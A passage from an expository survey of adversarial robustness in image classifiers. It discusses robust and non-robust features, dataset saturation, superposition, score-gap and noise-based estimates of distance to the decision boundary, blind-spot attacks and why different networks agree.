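where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137, and the classifier becomes roughly x1 + 1.7·x2. Its ordinary accuracy is 91% and its robust accuracy 77%. Adversarial training has reduced the weight on the fragile number without discarding it.

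### Training on altered images

To test the theory on real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with an adversarially trained network, assuming that it relies mainly on robust features. For each training image, they picked a starting image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. They gave the result the training image's label. Because the starting image was random, its original features did not help predict that label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard-trained network in place of the adversarially trained one.

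Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment. The table gives their accuracies (%) on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |
| Altered to match the adversarially trained network | Standard | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
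| Altered to match the standard network | Standard | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

At a perturbation size of 3/255, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. Since the network design and training method stayed the same, some of the original network's vulnerability must come from the dataset. But the gain had almost vanished at 8/255, and the altered images were a product of adversarial training. The attack also aimed at one chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so all the robust accuracies may be too high.

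In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse, building a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They chose a new class for each image, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole dataset appears mislabelled to a person. A network trained on it should be useless on ordinary test images unless the perturbations contain real information about the classes.

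The network did learn to classify the original CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Its accuracy was 63.3% when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule that moved every image of a class to the same new class. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10.

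The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, despite the lower accuracy. With random labels, a perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust cat features. The original images' features don't predict the random labels, so a network could learn from this slight change. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained on the randomly relabelled images, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the original test set, so robust features explain some of the 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-rule images, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Under the fixed rule, the robust features of a dog always accompany the same wrong label, so learning them lowers accuracy on the original test set. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore hard to explain without non-robust features.

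If different networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack on one should also work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Shared features could also explain why photographs in the Flickr search that resisted attack on three networks often resisted attack on a fourth.

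### Changing robustness without changing what pictures show

If robustness depends on a dataset's features, changing the pixels may alter it even when the subject of each picture stays recognisable. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested this by saturating CIFAR-10, which pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

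A saturation level of p = 2 leaves a picture unchanged. At p = 16, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.09 and 0.91, and at the highest level every value is 0 or 1. At each level, Ding and colleagues trained one network in the standard way and another adversarially, then tested both on pictures saturated to the same level.

| Saturation level p | Standard training, no attack (%) | Adversarial training, no attack (%) | Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 (%) |
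|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| 2 (original) | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 93.3 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| Infinite | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Between the original images and p = 16, the standard network lost about two percentage points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained network gained 36 points of robust accuracy. The highest level raised robust accuracy only slightly, to 79.7%, and destroyed information the standard network had been using.

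Smoothing MNIST digits, which replaces their sharp edges with greys, made them less robust. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on the most heavily smoothed ones, while standard training still reached at least 99% accuracy. The two accuracies also diverged when Ding and colleagues reduced pictures of clothing to outlines. Standard accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy after adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

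Ding and colleagues used the Bayes classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a task, to explain how ordinary and robust accuracy can diverge. If a change to the images is reversible, the Bayes classifier can undo it and classify the images as before, so its ordinary accuracy stays the same. But the limit on the attacker's perturbation applies to the changed images, and undoing the change can enlarge or shrink the perturbation, so robust accuracy can change.

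For example, suppose an input has 3,072 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, only the 6% of inputs whose first value lies within 8/255 of 0.5 are vulnerable. Ding and colleagues point out that a reversible rearrangement of the inputs can make the label depend on the sum of all the values instead. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, and the attacker can shift it by about 96, so practically every input is vulnerable. Without an attack, the Bayes classifier makes no errors in either version.

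Every successful attack in this example also changes the true label. These attacks would still count on benchmarks, but the Bayes classifier is perfectly robust in both versions by the test that Diochnos and colleagues prefer. The example therefore shows why the arrangement of the data matters, but it contains no feature that misleads the classifier.

Rounding also explains part of the effect of saturation. When every pixel is 0 or 1, a classifier can recover the original image exactly by rounding each perturbed value, so perturbations below 0.5 do no harm. Provable results are consistent with this. Ding and colleagues trained a network with provable robustness on MNIST digits rounded to black and white, and its provable error was 3.0%, compared with 37.7% for the same method on the original digits.

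Ding and colleagues also rejected two other explanations. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which gives the attacker less room, but letting the attack go outside the permitted range lowered robust accuracy by at most two points. Saturation also moves the classes further apart. To test whether this was the cause, they reduced the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of moderately smoothed digits. After this change, 98.6% of predictions on the black-and-white digits and 94.6% on the original ones still resisted attack, compared with 91.3% on the smoothed ones. Rounding would still work on the black-and-white digits in this test, because the reduced contrast leaves their values at about 0.09 and 0.91.

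### Adversarial examples without useful features

An attack can also succeed without changing any useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such attacks by searching for perturbations that made one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten similar networks kept the right one. The attacks worked on the intended network 98.6% of the time at 8/255, but produced the same wrong answer on a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

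Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of attack. Training on the PGD examples gave 23.7% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 2.5% for the new examples. The new perturbations therefore fooled the network without adding any pattern that another network could learn from.

Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. The pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier based on brightness can withstand a perturbation of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But when he trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its classification of almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

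Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted these results. They replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples use predictive features, not that all do, so fixing a network's other flaws would not end its vulnerability. They also saw the failure to transfer as support for their view, since perturbations without useful features did not fool other networks, and those networks learned nothing from them.

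Nakkiran's own figures raise a further doubt, because networks do not always prefer non-robust features, even when they can learn them. In the fixed-rule experiment, a network can follow either the perturbations, which point to the true class of ordinary test images, or the visible content, which points to the wrong one. Engstrom and colleagues reported that their networks favoured the perturbations. In Nakkiran's version with PGD at 8/255, the network chose the class suggested by the visible content for 40.4% of test images and the true class for only 23.7%. With a Euclidean budget, it chose the true class more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

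The definition of a non-robust feature is also too loose. Nakkiran notes that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images, because a function can behave differently at perturbed points that never occur in the data. Goh made a related point in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) by combining a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. The combination is useful and non-robust by the definition, although its fragile part doesn't help predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues answered that such combinations can't account for the fixed-rule result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the network would learn the wrong class from the robust part. That reply resolves the objection to the experiment, but the definition still can't be used to determine which features a particular photograph contains.

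Robust and non-robust features may not be separable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that recognises a cat partly by its whiskers is using real evidence, but an attacker can alter a few faint lines with a smaller perturbation than it would take to alter the shape of the whole animal. If this is right, removing all the fragile patterns from a picture would also remove some of its meaningful content.

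### Telling the two kinds of attack apart

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often attacks use predictive features. They reasoned that networks trained from different random starting weights learn much the same features but have different accidental flaws. For each successful attack on a network, they averaged the outputs of four similar networks and measured how much the perturbation changed that average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between sets of probabilities. They divided this distance by the typical distance between the outputs for unperturbed images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the average output as much as, for example, switching from a real dog to a real cat. A score near 0 means that the output barely changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an attack an adversarial bug.

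As a check, they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images slightly, as they had done during training. Ordinary PGD examples were still classified under the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time. Examples built by Nakkiran's method were classified under their original label again 86% of the time, as one would expect if they relied on accidental flaws in one network.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, counting scores below 0.10 as bugs.

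| Network | ε | Robust accuracy (%) | Bugs among successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| Standard training | 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| Standard training | 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Standard training on robustified images | 3/255 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
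| Standard training on robustified images | 8/255 | 2.0 | 9.6 |

Many successful attacks with small budgets are bugs, while nearly all those with large budgets change features that the other networks also use. After adversarial training, both kinds of attack need larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs an average change of about 3/255 to alter the features of a standard network and 13/255 for an adversarially trained one.

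The low share of bugs at 8/255 doesn't mean that features determine the robust radius. The attack ran for 100 steps and could keep altering an image long after the network's prediction had changed, so a perturbation that began as a bug could later gain features. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs often need a smaller change than features do, so for many images on standard networks the radius may reflect a quirk of one model.

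The last two rows of the table concern networks trained on pictures altered to match an adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are truly useful. Crawford and colleagues report that it also treated the weak robustness of such networks as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. They explain the weakness differently. At 8/255, about 90% of successful attacks on these networks changed predictive features, so the supposedly robust pictures must still contain non-robust features. This fits the idea that the two kinds of feature are entangled, and it means that Ilyas and colleagues removed fewer non-robust features than their description suggests.

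The metric will wrongly count an attack on a predictive feature as a bug if only one of the five networks has learned that feature. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuum, and that their assumption may fail when training runs differ greatly.

### Features that share directions inside a network

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units has only 20 independent directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if few of them are active at once and their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can raise "cat" by 0.2 directly, and by another 50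 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0 through the overlaps.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 artificial features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one attack. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. They couldn't control superposition in ResNet-18, a real image network, so they trained a second model to reconstruct its internal activity from a few features at a time. This model was more accurate on robust versions of ResNet-18, which they take as an indirect sign of less superposition.

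In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used another set of artificial tasks and calculated the best attack from the overlaps between classes. PGD found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated attack, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

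Their evidence from real images is weaker. They reduced the last layer of CIFAR-10 networks to a few dimensions and measured how well the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. In networks without this reduction, it rose from 0.14 under light weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) to 0.79 under heavy weight decay, which reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used. Overlap between classes therefore explains little in a CIFAR-10 network that has enough dimensions for its classes. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but these correlations don't measure that.

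Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, say it is unresolved how much superposition matters in ordinary deep networks. They cite work by Bereska and colleagues in which adversarial training sometimes increased the estimated number of features, whereas Gorton and Lewis's account would predict a decrease.

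If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a feature's robustness depends on how the network represents it. A network's response to whiskers, for example, could be easier to manipulate if their direction overlaps with those of other features than if they have a direction of their own. Some images might still be more robust than others across networks, because Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data from different random starts develop similar overlaps. But a different network design or training method could change which images are robust.

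### What the view predicts about single images

The earlier example with two numbers only partly supports the view's simplest prediction, that images with strong robust features resist attack on ordinary networks. The standard classifier x1 + 20·x2 resists attack on an input from the positive class when the input's score exceeds about 6. Within a class, x2 accounts for 80% of the variation in that score, so most of the inputs that resist do so because x2, the non-robust number, is unusually high. For the adversarially trained classifier, x1 + 1.7·x2, the robust number accounts for 97% of the variation. The two classifiers' scores have a correlation of only 0.59 within a class, so the sets of inputs that resist attack overlap but differ.

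A photograph could resist attacks on several standard networks because its outline is clear, or because it contains so much of some fragile pattern that the attack's perturbation budget is too small to reverse it. To separate these cases, a researcher could score each unperturbed photograph with an adversarially trained network, as a rough measure of its robust features. The researcher could then check whether the score predicts resistance on standard networks after accounting for those networks' confidence.

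The experiments above don't make this comparison. Ilyas and colleagues and Ding and colleagues report accuracies for whole datasets. Crawford and colleagues score individual images, but only those on which an attack succeeded, which leaves out the images that resisted attack. The texture statistics that Pestana and colleagues used to predict resistance come closer to making it, since smooth photographs would have less of the fine detail that might contain fragile patterns. But those statistics don't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

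## The view that robustness depends on the trained model

If a feature's robustness depends on how a network represents it, a photograph's resistance to attack may be a property of the network rather than the photograph. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label. The borders between regions with different labels form its decision boundary, and an image's robust radius is its distance to the nearest border. On this view, some images resist attack because current networks happen to place the boundary far from them. Different training could move it closer to those images and farther from others.

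Some training methods move the boundary deliberately. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a loss that adds a penalty of γ − R for each training image whose estimated distance R from the boundary is below a minimum γ. If γ is 0.5, an image at a distance of 0.2 adds 0.3 to the loss, and an image at 0.6 adds nothing. A misclassified image counts as having a negative distance, so it adds more than 0.5.

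In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 100 CIFAR-10 test images were from the decision boundary, using two network designs that also differed in accuracy. The training method affected the distances far more than the design or the accuracy did. Training can therefore change the distances, but it may not change how the images rank. If adversarial training doubled every distance, for example, the same images would still be the most robust.

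### Estimating the distance to the boundary

A network's scores give a quick estimate of an image's radius. Let g(x) be the gap between the two highest scores for the image x. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g · δ

where ∇g, the gradient of the gap, lists how fast the gap changes with each pixel value. The answer changes when the gap reaches zero. A change of Euclidean length r lowers the gap fastest when it points directly against the gradient, and it then lowers the gap by r times the gradient's length. The estimated radius is therefore

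r ≈ g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

Under the maximum norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute slopes. Both formulas are the same as for a linear classifier, except that they use the slopes at the image instead of the fixed weights.

When there are more than two classes, the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary, so *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) estimates the distance to the boundary for each of the other classes and takes the smallest. Suppose an image with two pixel values has a score of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 2 for "fox".

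| Other class | Gap | Gradient of the gap | Euclidean estimate | Maximum-norm estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | (3, −4) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Fox | 3 | (6, −8) | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/14 = 0.21 |

The boundary with "fox" is nearer, although "dog" has the higher score, because the gap to "fox" closes twice as fast.

The true radius can be larger or smaller than the estimate, because the slopes change as the image changes. A guaranteed lower bound uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the whole list of scores can change per unit of change in the image. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains how to get a safe radius from L and the score gap g. Under the Euclidean norm, a perturbation of size r can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·L·r, so the radius is at least g/(√2·L). This bound is usually much smaller than the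 true radius, because L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere. It also ranks images by their gaps alone, because L is the same for all of them.

### How many images lie close to the boundary

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, checked the estimate on every MNIST test image and found it accurate for images with small radii. They then simplified it by replacing each image's slope with the dataset average, which makes the estimated radius proportional to the gap. An attack of size ε should therefore succeed on images whose gap is below a constant times ε.

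Cubuk and colleagues then treated the scores as independent random draws and showed that small gaps should be spread evenly near zero. For example, if 2% of images have a gap below 0.1, about 4% should have one below 0.2. The share of images that an attack can flip should therefore grow in proportion to ε.

The measurements came close to this prediction. The extra error caused by the attack grew as a power of ε, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3 for the one-step attack and PGD. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for linear models and deep networks, including adversarially trained ones. The exponent was higher, between 1.8 and 2.5, for a one-step attack that aimed at the class with the lowest score.

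Cubuk and colleagues found the same pattern in random data. They trained a network on MNIST with shuffled labels until it had memorised all of them, and the exponent on those training images was 1.2. They also drew five million sets of ten random scores, and the small gaps between the top two scores had nearly the same distribution as in a network trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the pattern doesn't come from the content of the images, and that adversarial examples arise mainly from inherent uncertainty in networks' predictions.

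The pattern is weaker evidence for the model-based view than it seems, because any set of radii spread smoothly down to zero gives an exponent of about 1, whatever determines them. For example, if each image's radius were the same for every network, and the radii were evenly spread between 0 and 1, doubling ε would still double the number of successful attacks. The exponent also describes only how many images are vulnerable, not which ones.

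The law covers only the most fragile images, not those that resist much larger perturbations. On ImageNet it held for budgets below 0.2/255, where the attack already added 10 to 25 percentage points of error.

### Why the score gap is not enough

A large gap doesn't guarantee a large radius, because the gap may close quickly. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every gap ten times larger and every slope ten times steeper, so every radius stays the same. Adversarially trained networks have larger radii than standard ones despite having smaller gaps on average, so their slopes must be much gentler.

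Cubuk and colleagues tried to improve robustness by enlarging the gaps. They added a loss term that rewards confident predictions, which left fewer images with small gaps. The networks became more resistant to direct attacks, but not significantly more so to attacks generated using another network. Very high confidence can hide the gradients that direct attacks follow, so some of the apparent gain may have come from weaker attacks.

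Slopes also differ between images on the same network, so ranking images by gap works only if their slopes are similar. For example, an image with a gap of 4 and a slope of 20 has an estimated radius of 0.2, while one with a gap of 1 and a slope of 2 has an estimated radius of 0.5.

That condition holds for linear models, where the slope is the same for all images with the same two leading classes. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) reports that a function of the loss accounted for 93% of the variation in radius among 100 MNIST digits on such a model. It found a similar pattern, with some outliers, on two deep networks. But it estimated each radius by trying up to 5,000 random directions at each distance, a much weaker test than an attack.

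*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test on 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test estimated each radius with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. On 30 of the networks, the Kendall correlation between gap and radius was 0.68 to 0.85, so the gap correctly ordered about 84% to 93% of image pairs. On the other two it was 0.28 and 0.43, or about 64% and 72% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

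On those two networks, a cut-off on the gap that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged about 83% of the robust ones. On the other 30, such a cut-off flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust images. The two networks were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. Their internal activity still contained information about that distance. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small second network on this activity, its estimates had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the radius.

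Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the gap is a good guide to robustness when a network preserves distances, up to a constant factor, between its input and its last hidden layer. A perturbation of a given size then lowers the gap by about the same amount for every image. They did not test standard-trained networks, where nearly every image is vulnerable at the usual perturbation budgets. Raina and Gales found that, on such networks, high confidence is a poor guide to which images are universally robust. Even so, *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the gap as a common way to choose which images to attack during training.

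### Errors in random noise

Random noise provides another way to locate the boundary. Suppose a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of this noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d, the noisy image crosses it whenever this part exceeds d. The share μ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong is therefore Φ(−d/σ), which gives

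d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the example of a network that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The decision boundary is then 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, about 24 times as far. A network can therefore classify 99% of very noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example close to the original. To double the boundary's distance to 0.47, the network would have to misclassify fewer than two noisy copies in a million.

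Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. The median distances for groups of 50 images were mostly close to the formula's prediction. Nearby adversarial examples are therefore expected, given a flat boundary and the networks' error rates in noise.

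The formula is less reliable for single images. For one CIFAR-10 picture, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but the nearest one found was at 0.159. The prediction may contain a mistake, because the reported error rate for that picture, 0.21% at σ = 0.04, implies a distance of 0.11. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 for the label "miniature poodle", and an attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

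Real boundaries also curve. Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary point nearest to an image, then repeated the search in directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly. With ten classes, an image faces at most nine boundaries with other classes, so if they were all flat, the search would find no more boundary points after nine directions, setting aside complications from the limits on pixel values. A flat boundary is therefore a useful approximation near the closest point, but it doesn't describe the whole boundary.

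A stricter result holds for the noisy copies themselves, whatever the boundary's shape. Because the noise is Gaussian, the Gaussian formula from the theory of concentration applies exactly. If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were already close to this limit, so those networks could become much more robust on noisy images only by making fewer errors on them. The same link between noise and distance also underlies a method of proving robustness.

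Noise training and adversarial training both moved the boundary further from the original images and reduced errors in noise, but adversarial training moved the boundary more and reduced the errors less. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit the formula least well, with its nearest errors further away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than a standard one but was no more accurate in noise. These results support the claim that training determines where the boundary is, but they don't explain why it is further from some images than from others.

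### Distance from the training data

Training may move the decision boundary away mainly from images like those in the training set. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise at σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for such an effect in adversarially trained networks. They measured how far each test image was from the training data using a network's internal activity h(x) in a late layer:

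D(x) = average of ‖h(x) − h(t)‖₂ over the five training images t closest to x

If the five distances are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, D is 4. Distances between raw pixel values would be less useful, because shifting a picture slightly can change many pixels without changing what it shows.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the correctly classified test images by D, their distance from the training data, and attacked them. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the attacks succeeded more often on images with larger D. The trend was similar when they took h from a standard network, and on CIFAR-10 it persisted when they used up to 1,000 neighbours instead of five. They call the correlation strong, but show it only in charts, without a coefficient.

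The comparison between datasets is less clear. The attack succeeded on 6.4% of Fashion-MNIST images, 9.7% of MNIST images and 37.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The datasets fall in the same order on an estimate of how much their training and test distributions differ (0.046, 0.119 and 0.571). But the average distance to the nearest training images, after rescaling, was slightly greater for Fashion-MNIST (0.42) than for MNIST (0.40). Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, especially since each had a different perturbation budget.

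Zhang and colleagues then made new test images by changing the contrast and brightness of the old ones. They replaced each pixel value x, which lay between −0.5 and 0.5, with αx + β. The digits remained easy to read, and the MNIST network still classified at least 98.1% of them correctly. Yet attacks succeeded far more often on these images than on the originals. Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots.

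Lowering the contrast by a factor α also brings the images closer together, so a fair test reduces the attacker's budget by the same factor. The table gives the results with this reduced budget. The last two columns, which can be calculated from α and β, give brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| α | β | Budget | Successful attacks (%) | Background brightness | Highest background brightness under attack |
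|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 9.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 15.20 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 52.30 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 82.45 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 82.50 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 95.45 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 99.95 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The attack success rate rises steadily with the value in the last column. Zhang and colleagues' results for the full budget of 0.3 fit the same trend. For example, 75.2% of attacks succeeded when the background could reach 0.35.

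A simple explanation is that the network learned to treat any pixel darker than a certain level as black. Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3 would have taught it to ignore a black background raised to 0.3, but not one raised much further. A background that is already slightly grey needs a smaller perturbation to pass that level.

Distance from the training data, as measured by D, explains the result much less well. D helps to predict which ordinary test images will fail, but altering the digits hardly increased it, even though nearly all the altered digits failed. Zhang and colleagues could not reliably tell the altered digits from the originals by D.

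Networks with certified training had the same weakness. On one such MNIST network, attacks with a budget of 0.1 succeeded on 2.15% of the original digits. After a change of α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, they succeeded on 80.7%, even with the budget reduced to 0.09, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 97.4%. This doesn't contradict any proof, because a proof for one image doesn't cover a brighter copy outside the ball around that image.

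The altered digits are good evidence for the model-based view. A digit and its slightly greyer copy have the same label and shape, and people can read both easily, but only the original is robust. The difference appears to come from the boundary the network learned between black and grey.

### Why different models agree

The hardest fact for this view to explain is that an image that resists attack on one model is more likely to resist it on others. In the Flickr search, photographs that survived attacks on three networks were much more likely than others to survive on a fourth, which would not happen if the networks' decision boundaries were independent.

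The agreement has limits. Raina and Gales also tested how well three networks' confidence identifies CIFAR-10 images robust on a fourth. Under PGD, the F1 score was 0.291 for all images robust on the fourth network, and 0.288 after they excluded images robust on all of the first three. The small difference suggests that most images robust on the fourth network were not robust on all the others.

Shared training data could explain the agreement that remains. All the networks in the Flickr search were trained on ImageNet, so training may have moved their boundaries away from the same kinds of photographs. But the same data does not guarantee the same boundary, since Snapp and Shamir (2021) note in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* that networks with the same design and training data can still make different predictions on individual new examples.

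*Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries* (2020) cites earlier findings that one adversarial image often fools networks trained on separate datasets for similar tasks. This weakens the shared-data explanation but doesn't refute it. Separate datasets may come from similar sources, and an attack that works on two networks doesn't show that they rank thousands of images in the same order.

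Similar architectures are another possible cause. All seven networks in the Flickr search were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) compared networks that shared parameters but differed in size and shape. As the difference grew, a relative measure of how well attacks on one network worked on another fell from 1.00 to 0.65 for the one-step attack, but only to 0.95 for PGD. Moderate differences in design therefore matter little against a stronger attack such as PGD.

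Larger differences between models may matter more. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that deep networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by its closest training examples, were fairly resistant to attacks designed against other kinds of model. But weaknesses can be widely shared among deep networks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single perturbations that fool a network on many different images. Some of these perturbations also work well on other ImageNet architectures, which suggests that these networks' decision boundaries lie in similar directions from many photographs.

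Networks may also agree because they share biases that come from how they learn. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* measures the layer at which a network's internal activity settles on its final answer. Images whose answers settled in earlier layers had larger score gaps and larger estimated radii on average. If the same images are simple for most networks, the networks' boundaries may all lie far from those images, even if the networks share no training examples.

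This last explanation nearly implies that robustness depends on the image, since an image that is simple for every ordinary network must have some property that makes it so. It remains disputed whether other images would be simple under a different learning method. Evidence from whole datasets also suggests that robustness depends on the images. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) links robustness to how sharply labels change between nearby images in the training data. Networks trained on datasets with sharper changes were typically more vulnerable, which fits a theorem predicting smaller radii for them. When images with different labels are close together, there is less room for the boundary between them, regardless of the network.

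### An experiment to separate data from model

To find out how much of an image's radius comes from the image, a researcher could train many networks that differ as much as possible and compare each test image's radius across them. The networks should include convolutional and other designs, and should be split between at least two sets of training photographs that share no images. Ideally the sets would also come from different sources, because two halves of ImageNet would both reflect its collectors' choices. Repeating each training run from different random starts would show how much the radii vary by chance.

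The researcher would then measure every radius with the same norm and the same strong attack, using proofs as a check where the networks are small enough. For images that all the networks classify correctly, the radii could be split into parts:

log(radius) = overall average + image effect + network effect + remainder

Suppose two images have radii of 0.1 and 0.4 on one network, and 0.2 and 0.8 on another. The second network doubles both radii, so the remainder is zero and the images keep their order. If the second network's radii were instead 0.4 and 0.1, the images would have no consistent difference and all the variation would be in the remainder.

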